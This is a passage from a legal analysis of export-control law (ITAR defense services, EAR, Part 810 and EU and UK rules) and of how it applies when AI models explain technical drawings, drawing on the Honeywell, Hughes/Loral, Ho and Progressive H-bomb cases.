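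Honeywell faced 34 charges, according to Defense News' *Honeywell fined 13 million for defense export violations* (2021). In a voluntary disclosure in 2016, it identified 71 controlled drawings that it had exported without authorization between July 2011 and October 2015. It reported corrective measures to the department, but in 2018 it disclosed a second batch of at least 23 drawings. The recipients were in China, Taiwan, Canada, Ireland and Mexico.

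According to the charging document quoted in TWZ's *Honeywell Fined Millions Over Exporting Sensitive Info On F-22, F-35, And More*, the prints showed "layouts, dimensions, and geometries" for making castings and finished parts for aircraft, military electronics and gas turbine engines. The government concluded that some of the drawings sent to China had harmed national security, including drawings of engine parts for the F-35 and F-22 fighters and the B-1B bomber. It concluded the same about drawings in the second batch that showed parts of a helicopter engine.

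Honeywell agreed to a civil penalty of $13 million. The department suspended $5 million of it on condition that the company spend it on improving compliance. Because Honeywell had reported the violations itself and cooperated, the department did not bar it from defense exports.

Honeywell replied that the technology "is commercially available throughout the world" and that "No detailed manufacturing or engineering expertise was shared." Its first statement also said the technology had no impact on national security. TWZ later published a correction in which Honeywell acknowledged that officials had found an impact.

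The ITAR covered Honeywell's prints, even though the company may well have been right about the expertise, which production drawings usually omit. GW Thompson Law's *DDTC Consent Agreement Highlights Technical Data Export Challenges* explains that the department treated the prints as technical data because they contained information required for manufacture. It adds that some employees had not checked how the drawings were classified or had classified them wrongly, and that staff had bypassed a file-exchange tool that would have required a classification before each transfer.

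A bare drawing mattered partly because of who received it. A casting company that quotes for aircraft parts already knows how to cast metal but does not know the shape of the part. The EAR calls this kind of information "build-to-print technology", which BIS defines as production technology sufficient for an "inherently capable" user to make or repair an item from engineering drawings. The user gets no design methodology or detailed process know-how and needs no help from the provider. Honeywell's description of what it withheld comes close to this definition, but BIS still classes build-to-print technology as production technology.

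The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the charges or decided whether every dimension on the prints was "required". The agreement is evidence of how the State Department enforces the definition, and it gives developers a reason to be careful with tasks that seem to involve no engineering judgment. If a user uploads a photograph of a controlled print and a model turns it into a table of dimensions or a computer-aided design file, the output contains the same technical data as the print. A model that refused every question about how the part works could still pass on the information that mattered most to a foreign supplier.

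A controlled drawing does not make every explanation of it controlled. An engineer who explains what the surface-finish symbol means on a print of an F-35 part is teaching a drafting convention that also applies to the farm pump. The explanation becomes a problem when it conveys the part's particular dimensions or the manufacturing expertise that Honeywell said it had withheld. If a supplier cannot make the part from the print alone and calls the engineer for that expertise, the exchange goes beyond build-to-print technology, and the help may also be a defense service under the ITAR.

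## When helping is controlled even if the facts are public

An engineer may need the State Department's approval to help a foreign supplier make a part of a military item from a drawing, even if everything the engineer says comes from textbooks. General engineering principles are not technical data, so the information itself is not controlled, but the ITAR controls the help separately.

### The defense service

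Section 120.32 of the ITAR, as published on eCFR, defines a defense service. Its main clause covers assistance to a foreign person in any of fifteen activities involving a "defense article", a military item on the Munitions List. These activities include design, testing, repair and destruction. The clause's only example of assistance is training, and the definition does not specify how much help counts. Another clause covers military training of foreign forces, including by correspondence course.

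The clause is broader than the definition of technical data, partly because it does not contain the word "required". If product X from the 400 MHz example were a military radio, showing a foreign factory how to solder it would be assistance in manufacturing it, even though every electronics factory solders. The clause also applies regardless of what the helper knows or what the recipient's purpose is, and the item doesn't have to be American. If a foreign company designed and built its own rocket, an American engineer who helps repair it is still providing a defense service.

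Under section 124.1(a), reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, Americans must get approval before providing a defense service "whether or not technical data is to be disclosed or used". The rule's example is a service in which all the information the American relies on is in the public domain. The same sentence appears in an older version of the rules, the State Department's *ITAR Part 124*.

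The rule seems to conflict with section 125.1 of the ITAR (eCFR, *Exports subject to this part*), which exempts public domain information from control. The two are consistent if the exemption covers the information but not the work of applying it. On that reading, a publisher can sell a truly public radar repair manual to anyone, but an engineer who uses it to fix a foreign army's radar needs approval.

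This matters more for interpretation than for almost any other kind of help. Someone whose rocket pump leaks could in principle read everything published about seals and still not know which fact explains the leak. An engineer who looks at the drawing, asks two questions and points to the ring's finish has disclosed nothing unpublished about seals, but has diagnosed a problem the recipient couldn't. Checking each sentence of the answer against published sources would not show whether the engineer had provided a service.

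Approval usually takes the form of a technical assistance agreement. The American company has to describe the item and the assistance, name the countries involved and state how long the arrangement will last. These requirements suit a firm with a foreign customer. A developer whose model answers anonymous users could not meet them, even if a model can perform a service at all.

The exemptions show which help officials worry about least. Americans don't need an agreement to train the recipient of a lawfully exported item in its basic operation and maintenance. NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden can also get more extensive maintenance help for many items without one, including changes that make equipment more reliable, but not upgrades to its performance. The supporting data may not include design methodology, engineering analysis or manufacturing know-how, so an American can often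 explain to an ally how to replace a part but needs approval to explain the reasons for its design.

### Hughes and the Long March 2E

The best-documented disputes over defense services began after Chinese rockets failed and destroyed American-built satellites. In the 1990s, American manufacturers used China's Long March rockets to launch satellites cheaply. Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, explains that these rockets were derived from ballistic missiles and developed alongside them. When a rocket failed, the satellite's maker wanted the fault fixed before risking another satellite, but helping China fix the rocket could also help it fix its missiles.

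Hughes, a satellite maker in California, faced this problem in December 1992, when a Long March 2E rocket exploded about 48 seconds after liftoff, carrying the Hughes-built Optus B2 satellite. The company's chief technologist, Al Wittmann, soon concluded that the fairing, the part of the rocket that protects the satellite during the climb, had failed. The House Select Committee that later investigated, often called the Cox Committee, found that Hughes's license barred any technical assistance that might help China improve its rockets, unless the State Department separately approved it.

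Hughes staff knew that advice on the fairing might be controlled. In April 1993, an employee in the Washington office reported that a State Department official had said informally that even a "professional opinion" on the fairing's deficiencies was probably technical data. A slide for senior managers warned that the company was unlikely to get a license to discuss the design. Hughes still sent the Chinese side some simplified suggestions, such as adding a bracket and strengthening the rivets. Hughes said that a Defense Department monitor had cleared them, and his signature is on a fax sheet. The monitor doubted that he had approved them and said he had no authority to do so.

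Hughes's export control coordinator called the suggestions "fairly generic". The wording probably was, since any structural engineer knows that stronger rivets make a stronger joint, but Hughes told one manufacturer which joint on one rocket to strengthen. Stephen Cunningham, who led the company's investigation, first said that the suggestions alone would not improve the fairing without further analysis. After investigators read him the definition of a defense service, he agreed that the changes would be a modification, that modifying a defense article required a license, and that Hughes had not obtained one.

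A second Long March 2E exploded on January 26, 1995, about 50 seconds into its flight, and destroyed Hughes's Apstar 2 satellite. According to the House Select Committee's *Satellite Launches in the PRC*, the Chinese engineers had added rivets after the first failure but not made the structural changes Hughes recommended, because that would have meant admitting fault. Wittmann said Apstar 2 would have reached orbit if they had followed all his advice.

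The Commerce Department had licensed the Apstar 2 launch, but the State Department still controlled anything that could improve the rocket. Hughes staff met Commerce officials in March 1995, and the Hughes coordinator said both sides agreed on that division of authority. But a Commerce official later approved the release of Hughes's findings to China without consulting the State or Defense Departments. He told the House committee that he had assumed the fairing was part of the satellite, and he acknowledged the mistake.

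Hughes's engineers had by then worked closely with their Chinese counterparts for months. In a December 1998 assessment that Kan summarizes, the Defense Department found that Hughes had pointed out serious flaws in how the Chinese engineers modeled the air loads on the fairing. It had also shown them how to improve their coupled loads analysis, which predicts how a rocket and its satellite shake each other in flight. The department said this assistance was a defense service under the State Department's jurisdiction. In a report the same month, the State Department called the lessons "inherently applicable" to missiles as well as satellite launchers.

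Hughes denied that it had advanced China's missiles and pointed out that the Commerce Department had approved its report. China disputed that it had learned anything important. In a rebuttal posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999), the Chinese side said it had mature experience in fairing design and that other Long March rockets still flew successfully with the same type of fairing and no reinforcement.

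Help can meet the definition of a defense service whether or not it worked or benefited a missile. Hughes had helped a foreign company modify a rocket, and rockets are on the Munitions List. There was still a real dispute over military benefit. The House committee reported agreement within the government that any improvement would be to the reliability of Chinese missiles, not their range or accuracy, and China's deployed missiles did not use fairings.

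### Loral's review committee

The next failure led to a case in which the Americans mainly raised questions and doubts. On February 15, 1996, a Long March 3B carrying the Intelsat 708 satellite tipped over as it left the launch pad and hit a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, while other accounts put the number at about 100. Space Systems/Loral, an American company, had built the satellite.

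Within two weeks, the state-owned launch company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, blamed the rocket's guidance unit, and its engineers concluded that a wire in the unit had broken. Insurers wanted outsiders to check the finding before they would cover more launches. At Great Wall's invitation, a senior Loral executive, Wah Lim, chaired a review committee that included four engineers from Loral and two from Hughes. The review committee met Chinese engineers in California in April and then in Beijing. The House Select Committee found that Loral knew from the start that it had no license for this work.

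A Loral export control officer had told the reviewers at their first meeting not to disclose anything that would improve Chinese rockets or missiles. They had also accepted a charter to assess the Chinese plans for correcting the fault. It is hard to see how they could have obeyed both. One participant told investigators that someone looking for the cause of a failure could "ask leading questions which you're not supposed to."

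The House Select Committee's *Technical Aspects of Technology Transfer During the Loral Failure Investigation* reconstructs what the reviewers said. They accepted the broken wire as the most probable cause but not as proven. The Chinese simulation matched the flight data for only about the first six seconds, and the reviewers insisted that any explanation account for all 22. They also kept returning to a reading from another part of the guidance unit that the Chinese engineers had dismissed. In May, Loral faxed the reviewers' preliminary report to Great Wall before any American official had seen it.

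The Chinese engineers then ran the longer simulation, found that their explanation did not fit, and traced the fault to the part the reviewers had asked about. The House committee thought the comments could well have helped the engineers find the answer sooner, but said nobody could know how much influence the comments had.

Officials learned of the review by chance, when Robert Kovac, an export analyst at the Defense Department, read in a trade newspaper that Lim had faxed a failure report to China. Kovac called Loral to ask whether it had a license. The State Department ordered Loral and Hughes to stop and to disclose what they had done. Defense officials concluded that both companies had committed a serious violation by "having performed a defense service without a license".

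In its June 1996 disclosure to the State Department, Loral admitted that its export procedures were deficient but said that its staff had acted in good faith and that the harm appeared minimal. Two years later, it said that the Chinese alone had investigated the failure and had found a defective solder joint, which it called a "low-tech" matter. It said that the reviewers had agreed with that finding, run no tests of their own and conveyed no significant technology. Hughes said in its disclosure that its employees' part in the review had involved no unauthorized export.

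Much of Loral's account is compatible with the government's. The reviewers apparently did not hand over a drawing or guidance technology, and some of their written advice, such as improving quality control, could have come from a management textbook. But they had studied this particular guidance unit and told its makers that their explanation was incomplete. An interagency team that reviewed the case in 1998 was most concerned that Chinese engineers had been exposed to Western diagnostic methods, which could make all their rockets and missiles more reliable. A model that diagnoses the leaking seal by asking how the user finished the rings and rejecting an explanation that does not fit is helping in much the same way.

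The House committee also faulted Loral for giving the reviewers inaccurate instructions about releasing public domain information to foreigners. Under section 124.1(a), the reviewers' assistance would have needed approval even if they had used only published facts.

Officials disagreed about the damage, as they had over Hughes. Kan reports that a classified 1997 Defense Department study found harm to national security, while the CIA's analysis at the time found no proliferation concerns. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said any transfers had improved Chinese missiles only incrementally. Such evidence can affect a penalty or a decision to prosecute, but it did not affect whether Loral had needed approval.

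### The settlements

Loral settled with the State Department in January 2002, without admitting or denying the charges. It agreed to pay a $14 million civil fine and to spend at least $6 million on compliance, $2 million of which it had already spent. The Justice Department ended its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes the same month.

Hughes held out longer. In December 2002, the State Department charged Hughes Electronics and Boeing Satellite Systems, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000, with 123 violations concerning the rocket failures of 1995 and 1996 and several other satellite projects, including Optus B2. At a briefing the next month, the State Department (2003) said the companies had acted despite repeated warnings. In its charging letter, the department also contrasted them with Loral, saying they had failed to recognize how serious the violations were.

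The companies signed a consent agreement in March 2003 with a $32 million penalty, which SpaceNews reported as settling all 123 charges. They would pay $20 million in cash and spend $8 million on compliance, and the government credited them with $4 million they had already spent. Hughes was to pay about $15 million of the fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology*. Each company would also appoint an outside compliance officer to monitor exports, particularly to China (Boeing, 2003).

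The two companies now accepted the government's reasoning that helping a launch operator could aid missile development, and they expressed regret for not obtaining licenses. But companies that want to keep exporting have strong reasons to sign such statements, and no court ruled on whether the reviewers' questions amounted to assistance.

A third satellite case tested whether a company can make its advice safe by removing the sensitive facts. In 1994 Martin Marietta, later part of Lockheed Martin, assessed a Chinese motor for moving a satellite into its final orbit. Kan recounts that the Defense Department blacked out all but five pages of the 50-page assessment before the company shared it with Great Wall. The State Department charged in 2000 that the company had already sent unedited copies to the satellite's owner in Hong Kong, and that even the redacted version provided technical assistance.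 It also charged that the company had confirmed something the Chinese engineers already believed from test results, that the insulation was faulty. Lockheed denied breaking the law and said it had a Commerce Department license, but it agreed to $13 million in penalties.

### Nuclear consulting and the Ho case

Like the defense service rule, the Department of Energy's Part 810 rule applies to help as well as documents. Unlike that rule, it is triggered by the foreign nuclear activity that the help contributes to. Help with commercial reactors counts, even for peaceful purposes, because uranium fuel produces plutonium as it burns. Helping with a foreign power station can therefore mean taking part in the production of special nuclear material.

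Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, an American nuclear engineer, went to prison for arranging this kind of help. Ho ran a consulting firm in Delaware and worked for China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company. Prosecutors said that from 1997 to 2016 he recruited experts from the American nuclear industry to advise the company, and helped arrange their contracts, travel and pay. The experts worked on a small reactor, fuel assemblies, detectors used inside a reactor core, and checks of reactor software. The general authorization for such work did not cover China, and Ho had no specific authorization from the Secretary of Energy.

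Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorization. That August, a federal judge in Tennessee sentenced him to two years in prison and fined him $20,000.

Much of Ho's contribution was finding people who knew the answers. Part 810 covers indirect as well as direct participation, so he could violate it without explaining any diagrams himself. The prosecutors also did not have to show that anyone meant to build a weapon, whereas the recipient's intended use could matter under the Edler reading of the ITAR.

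Part 810 exempts transfers of publicly available information and technology, which makes it more permissive than the ITAR about published facts. An American expert could have sent the Chinese company a published paper on fuel assemblies. Advising the company on its own design would have been harder to fit within the exemption, given the Energy Department's warning about unpublished interpretations of public information. Ho pleaded guilty, so no trial tested where the exemption ends.

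### Rules that depend on purpose and knowledge

Other rules on assistance apply only when the helper knows, or an official has said, that the help may serve a forbidden purpose.

The EU's Regulation 2021/821 defines technical assistance broadly enough to include advice by telephone. But a provider needs authorization only if the assistance relates to a listed dual-use item and the authorities have said that the item may be meant for a weapon of mass destruction, a missile that could deliver one, or certain military uses, such as military use in a country under an arms embargo. A provider who learns of such a purpose independently must tell the authorities, who then decide whether authorization is needed. Member states can extend the rule to unlisted items. The regulation exempts assistance that consists of passing on public domain information, and help for recipients in several allied countries,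 including the United States.

The UK's rules on weapons of mass destruction restrict technical assistance related to making, maintaining or using anything that the provider knows is meant for such weapons or the missiles that carry them. The restriction also applies if the government has warned the provider, or if the provider has grounds for suspicion and has not made reasonable inquiries. Because the rules do not depend on a list of items, help with an ordinary pump can need a license.

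Section 744.6 of the EAR works in a similar way for Americans, wherever they are. Without a license, they may not "support" nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or the military intelligence services of certain countries. The exact prohibitions vary by country. Support includes performing any service the person knows may assist any of these, even if no item in the transaction falls under the EAR. The section also lets BIS notify people that a particular activity needs a license, as it did in 2022 for some work on advanced chips in China.

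In Canada, by contrast, controlled "technology" includes technical assistance needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, as Lavallée and Martini (2026) explain in *Anatomy of AI projects from the vantage point of export controls*. As under the ITAR, the first question for a Canadian engineer is therefore whether the assistance relates to a listed item.

| Rule | Does the item matter? | Does the end use matter? | Does the helper's knowledge matter? |
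|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR defense service | Yes, it must be a defense article, except in military training | No | Not for needing approval, though a criminal conviction requires willfulness |
| Part 810 | The nuclear activity matters more than any single item | Peaceful use does not exempt it | Not in the basic test |
| EU Regulation 2021/821 | Usually, it must be on the dual-use list | Yes | Yes, or notice from the authorities |
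| UK rules on weapons of mass destruction | No | Yes | Yes, or a warning or grounds for suspicion |
| EAR 744.6 | No | Yes, or the end user | Yes, or notice from BIS |

Suppose an engineer explains to a foreign workshop why an unlisted farm-pump seal leaks. None of these rules requires a license for that. If the engineer learns that the workshop is fitting the same seal to equipment for making nerve agents, the British rules and section 744.6 apply, even though the seal, the drawing and the advice are unchanged. The EU rule might not, because the seal is not on the dual-use list. If the seal is instead part of a military rocket's engine pump, an American engineer needs approval to provide a defense service, even without knowing what the rocket is for.

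A model's developer faces a different problem under each kind of rule. If control depends on the item, the model has to identify from a drawing what the part belongs to, which may be impossible. If it depends on purpose and knowledge, the user's remarks about the project matter a great deal, and the drawing may hardly matter.

### The 2024 proposal

The State Department has tried more than once to redefine "defense service". In 2011, it proposed limiting the definition's main clause to assistance that used "other than public domain data", which would have reversed the rule in section 124.1(a) for most engineering help. It did not adopt the change.

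The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), a proposal published that July, took the opposite approach. It kept the main clause but changed "including training" to "including training or consulting", and it added disabling and degrading an item to the list of activities. The department said that adding "consulting" clarified the existing control without extending it. The proposal also dropped the clause that makes handing over technical data a defense service, because other sections already control that transfer.

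The larger change added two entries to the Munitions List for help that need not involve any military item. One covered paid assistance with the intelligence activities of a foreign government or force. The other covered help in organizing military or paramilitary forces, planning their operations, or improving their capabilities through training and advice. The department reasoned that such help could destabilize a region as much as a shipment of weapons could.

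Both entries exempted training and advice "entirely composed of" general principles commonly taught in schools and universities. An instructor who explained how radio waves travel would have been exempt, but one who applied the lesson to a particular unit's radios might not have been. The exemption did not extend to the main clause, so it would not have covered an engineer who used first-year physics to help a foreign company repair a missile.

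Lawyers objected that the new terms had no clear limits. ArentFox Schiff's *Does the Proposed New ITAR Definition of 'Defense Services' Catch More* called the intelligence entry "shockingly broad", partly because the proposal did not define "intelligence activities". The firm also thought the department's explanation of "consulting" went far beyond what the word suggested, because it included giving foreigners the means to run their own training. It also noted that the exemption mentioned general principles but not other public domain information, which reinforced the view that a defense service can consist entirely of public facts.

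The department limited the intelligence entry to paid help to avoid covering hobbyists who comment on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine. ArentFox Schiff asked whether it also meant to exempt an American who helped Russian or Iranian intelligence for free. The department had asked for better criteria and suggested considering whether the foreign person had requested the help. That might separate a hired analyst from a hobbyist, but it would exclude few of a chatbot's answers, since users request nearly all of them.

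BIS published a companion proposal the same day, using powers that Congress had expanded in 2022. It would have extended the EAR's restrictions on Americans' support to cover foreign military users, military production and more intelligence services. It would also have revised the definition of "support" in response to public requests for clarification.

Comments on both proposals closed on September 27, 2024. As of June 8, 2026, nearly two years after the State Department published its proposal, the definition of a defense service still had the old wording. It did not include "consulting" or define "assistance".

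## Published facts, general principles and new combinations of them

Most of the information in a model's explanation of an ordinary drawing is already published, and export law largely does not control such information. The Wassenaar Arrangement generally exempts basic scientific research and information in the public domain, as SIPRI notes. But each government writes its own version of these exemptions, and the two main sets of American rules define public information differently. The exemptions also cover only the information, so an American who uses public facts to help a foreign company repair a missile still needs approval for the defense service.

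### What counts as public

Under the EAR, unclassified technology is "published" once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further dissemination. The examples in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. Other routes can also qualify if they meet the general test. A manuscript is exempt even while a journal's editors and reviewers are considering it, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

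The ITAR's term is "public domain", which here has nothing to do with copyright. Information must be published and generally accessible through one of the eight channels listed in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*: bookstores and newsstands, unrestricted subscriptions, periodicals with a certain mailing privilege, libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, releases approved by the responsible government agency, and fundamental research at accredited American universities. The list is closed and does not include ordinary websites.

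Some institutions read the ITAR's definition of public domain more generously. University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* counts websites with no access controls. But the channel closest to a website, unlimited distribution "in any form", requires prior government approval. The State Department proposed a new definition in June 2015, according to BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, but the eight existing channels were still in force in February 2026. A developer would take a risk by assuming that its model can freely explain a drawing of a missile part just because the drawing appears in search results.

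Suppose an American company gives copies of a dimensioned fuel pump drawing to every visitor who wants one at an open trade show in Paris. If the pump falls under the EAR, the drawing is published. If the pump belongs to a missile on the Munitions List, the drawing does not meet the ITAR's test, because a trade show counts only if it is in the United States. The company cannot use the EAR's easier test for the missile pump, because the EAR do not apply to items that the State Department alone controls.

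The ITAR's test is occasionally easier to meet than the EAR's. A drawing that the Defense Department has cleared for public release is exempt under the ITAR even if nobody has released it yet, because section 125.4, as published on eCFR, does not require publication after clearance. Under the EAR, someone normally has to make the information available or submit it for publication.

A drawing in a published patent passes both tests, but BIS's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* exempts only technology "contained in" the patent. If the patent shows the shape of a pump's seal but not the finish of its rings, an engineer who explains the shape is repeating exempt information, while one who specifies the right finish needs another exemption or has to show that the finish was never controlled.

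The format of published information can also matter, which is unusual in these rules. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form can remain subject to them. The EAR also cover certain files for making firearms, even after they are posted online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. An ordinary drawing of the same part on the same website would count as published.

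### Research, teaching and general descriptions

The other exemptions protect research, teaching and the things companies say about their products. The American rules differ here too.

| Information | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research results intended for publication | Exempt, with no limit to universities | Exempt if the research is at an accredited American university |
| Teaching | Exempt if released in a catalog course or its laboratory | General principles are exempt if schools and universities commonly teach them |
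| Descriptions of a system | Exempt if not proprietary | Exempt if general, along with basic marketing information on function or purpose |

The EAR's research exemption covers technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, even before it appears in print. Under BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, research qualifies if scientists ordinarily publish and share such results, and if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may briefly delay publication to protect a patent, or check that the paper does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets. The exemption ends if the researchers later decide to keep the results to themselves.

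The exemption covers the results of research but not its inputs. If a company lends a university an unpublished drawing of a controlled pump for a study of seal wear, the findings may be exempt while the drawing remains controlled. If a user uploads the drawing and truthfully says it is for research, the restrictions on discussing it therefore still apply.

The EAR exempts teaching based on where it happens, while the ITAR exempts it based on what is taught. The EAR's exemption for catalog courses covers a professor who explains centrifugal pumps in a listed university course. A model that gives a stranger the same lecture isn't teaching a catalog course, so its developer would have to rely on the material being published, which it nearly always is for a textbook subject. The ITAR exempts general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles no matter who explains them. Neither exemption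 clearly covers a teacher who applies those principles to an unpublished military drawing to work out something about the part it shows.

### Answers that no source contains

Suppose the public brochure for a military pump gives the motor speed and maximum lift, but nobody has ever published the impeller diameter. The diameter can be calculated from those two figures with the textbook rule used for the farm pump, which is a general principle. Suppose also that the diameter is "required" for making the pump, so that an unpublished drawing showing it would be technical data. Can a model tell a foreign user the calculated diameter?

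Khawam argues in a December 2025 article for Just Security that models can gather dispersed public facts into structured guidance, or extrapolate from them, and so produce controlled information that appears in none of their sources. On this view, the diameter isn't public merely because a model worked it out from a public brochure.

The article also points out that some training data may not have been public in the legal sense. A drawing from an open website might count as published under the EAR but not have been released through a channel the ITAR recognizes. Nor does a model publish an answer by giving it, even if anyone can use the model, because each answer goes to a particular person rather than to the public.

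As the last of these points says, a private answer is not publication, but that matters only when the content is new. A page that is already public stays public when a librarian reads it aloud to one visitor. An older set of official questions and answers on the EAR, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, exempted technology "made public by the transaction in question", such as research sent to a foreign publisher, but a private chat does not make its content public.

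The argument against controlling new combinations of public facts starts from the purpose of the exemptions. Khawam's article itself explains that controlling widely available information would be futile and would restrict legitimate research and public discussion. If every fact is public, a foreign engineer can collect the facts and do the arithmetic, as engineers and scientists have always done. A review article may combine hundreds of results for the first time, and a consultant may be paid mostly for knowing which few matter. The definitions of "published" and "public domain" do not mention combinations, and officials could have included a restriction on combining public facts if they had wanted one.

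There is also the practical objection that an exporter would have to know everything ever published on the subject to know that a combination was new. An engineer might search for a week and still miss a 1960s thesis that gives the diameter. A model's developer would face the same problem millions of times a day, often without knowing which documents had contributed to an answer.

For the impeller, Khawam's reading fits the words of the rules better. Both rules exempt information that has become available to the public, and the diameter has not. Controlling it may be pointless because other people could have calculated it, but neither rule exempts information just because it could have been published. The reply is stronger when a model only arranges material. If the model could quote every statement in a list from a published source, the list adds only the convenience of having the statements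 together. The ITAR similarly exempts revised copies of technical data that the government has already authorized for the same recipient, provided the changes are "solely editorial" and add nothing to the technology.

Selecting among published values falls between arranging them and calculating new ones. Suppose three published papers each recommend a different clearance for the same seal, and only one of them works. A model that lists all three has arranged public facts. If it correctly picks the one that works, its answer still contains only public numbers, but which number is right may not be public. The person asking may have needed only that information, as the Iraqi team did when it asked Schaab whether German industry still used the design in an assembly drawing.

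Even so, most combinations are not controlled, because a new one is controlled only if it meets the same definitions as any other information. A model can invent a new way to stop a farm pump from leaking without producing anything that an entry covers.

A developer could reduce the uncertainty by having the model find a published source for each specific claim about a listed item, including any claim that one published value is the right one. This would separate answers that repeat the literature from answers that add to it, although failing to find a source would not prove that a claim was controlled, and finding one on a website would not always satisfy the ITAR. California's law on frontier AI has its own exclusion for publicly accessible outputs, but it deals with catastrophic risk and gives no exemption from federal export rules.

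### The hydrogen bomb article

The United States government once argued in court that public facts can become secret when someone combines them. In February 1979, the freelance writer Howard Morland finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article for the political magazine *The Progressive*. Morland said it came entirely from unclassified sources. An editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy.

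The department replied that much of the article was "restricted data" under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, told officials he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could have uncovered such an important secret so easily. The government then asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication.

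The government's lawyers argued that the article contained a core of information that had never been published. They also argued that the government could classify information from the public domain if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", it threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country. They believed the danger came from presenting certain concepts together for the first time. The magazine answered that anyone who searched diligently could find the material, and that other nations already had it or could get it.

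On March 26, 1979, the judge granted a preliminary injunction, which was to last until a full trial. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) found that the article contained concepts vital to the weapon that he could not find in the public realm. He accepted that scattered public sources had already disclosed some of its other content, but he thought the article was more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in the open literature. That literature suggested several possible designs and nowhere correctly described the type the United States used.

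Warren also gave weight to the expertise Morland had needed to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and to ask the right questions or guess correctly. As a comparison, Warren cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine. His result was not obvious to other readers of the magazine.

The judge did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. Building such a weapon takes a large industry and many capable scientists, he wrote, but the article could help a medium-sized nation move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear war. He ruled for the government because only the second mistake could never be corrected.

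The magazine appealed, but disclosures by other people soon made the injunction pointless. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that they said revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also published. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

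The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit never ruled on whether Warren was right. Its October 1 entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records only a dismissal. Warren had decided only that the government was likely to win at trial. Because he found that some of the concepts were not public, he did not have to decide whether a new combination of entirely public facts would have been enough to justify the order.

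The case also gives weaker support for controlling synthesis under the ITAR or the EAR than it first appears. The Atomic Energy Act defines restricted data as "all data" on certain nuclear subjects, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. It has no general exemption for published information. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone has the idea, wherever it came from. The export rules expressly exempt public information, so a court applying them would have to decide whether the combination is public, a question that mostly doesn't arise under the Act.

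Still, the dispute shows how hard that question is to answer, even with leading experts on both sides. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the article, while the Argonne physicists believed they could point to sources that did. The two positions may be closer than they look, because the Argonne physicists wrote after the government had gone to court over the article and Bethe had sworn that it described the weapon's essential design. This confirmed what Morland could only have inferred, so readers by then knew which of the possible designs in the literature to take seriously.

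Warren's point about skill is harder to apply to a capable model. In 1979, few people had both the knowledge to recognize the relevant facts and the perseverance to collect them, so the difficulty of gathering scattered facts partly protected them. That protection disappears if a model can do the work for anyone who asks. One could conclude that the facts were never really secret and that controlling the combination is futile, or that a model gives a new user the secret by combining them. The legal tests for public information do not settle this question, because they depend on what someone has made available, not on how easily a reader could put it together.

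### Free speech

A rule against telling people something new about public facts restricts speech, which in the United States raises a First Amendment question. The exemptions for public information help keep the export rules constitutional. When the Ninth Circuit upheld Chi Mak's conviction, it relied partly on the exemptions for published material. If courts read those exemptions narrowly, to exclude new combinations of public facts, the rules would be easier to challenge.

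Courts have mostly addressed this question in cases about computer files. Defense Distributed publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working single-shot plastic pistol. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?*, New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company sued, and in February 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the company had not given enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

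The court refused a rehearing in April. In its petition to the Supreme Court that August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", or only when there are further signs that it is expressive. The company argued that the Third Circuit's ruling conflicted with those of other appeals courts.

An explanation of a drawing is easier to defend as speech than a file for printing a pistol, because a person has to read the explanation and decide what to do with it. But a model can answer the same request in several forms. If a user uploads a drawing of a bracket, the model might explain in a paragraph how to machine it or write the file that drives the machine tool. That file is closer to the ones in the New Jersey case, even if both answers give the same dimensions.

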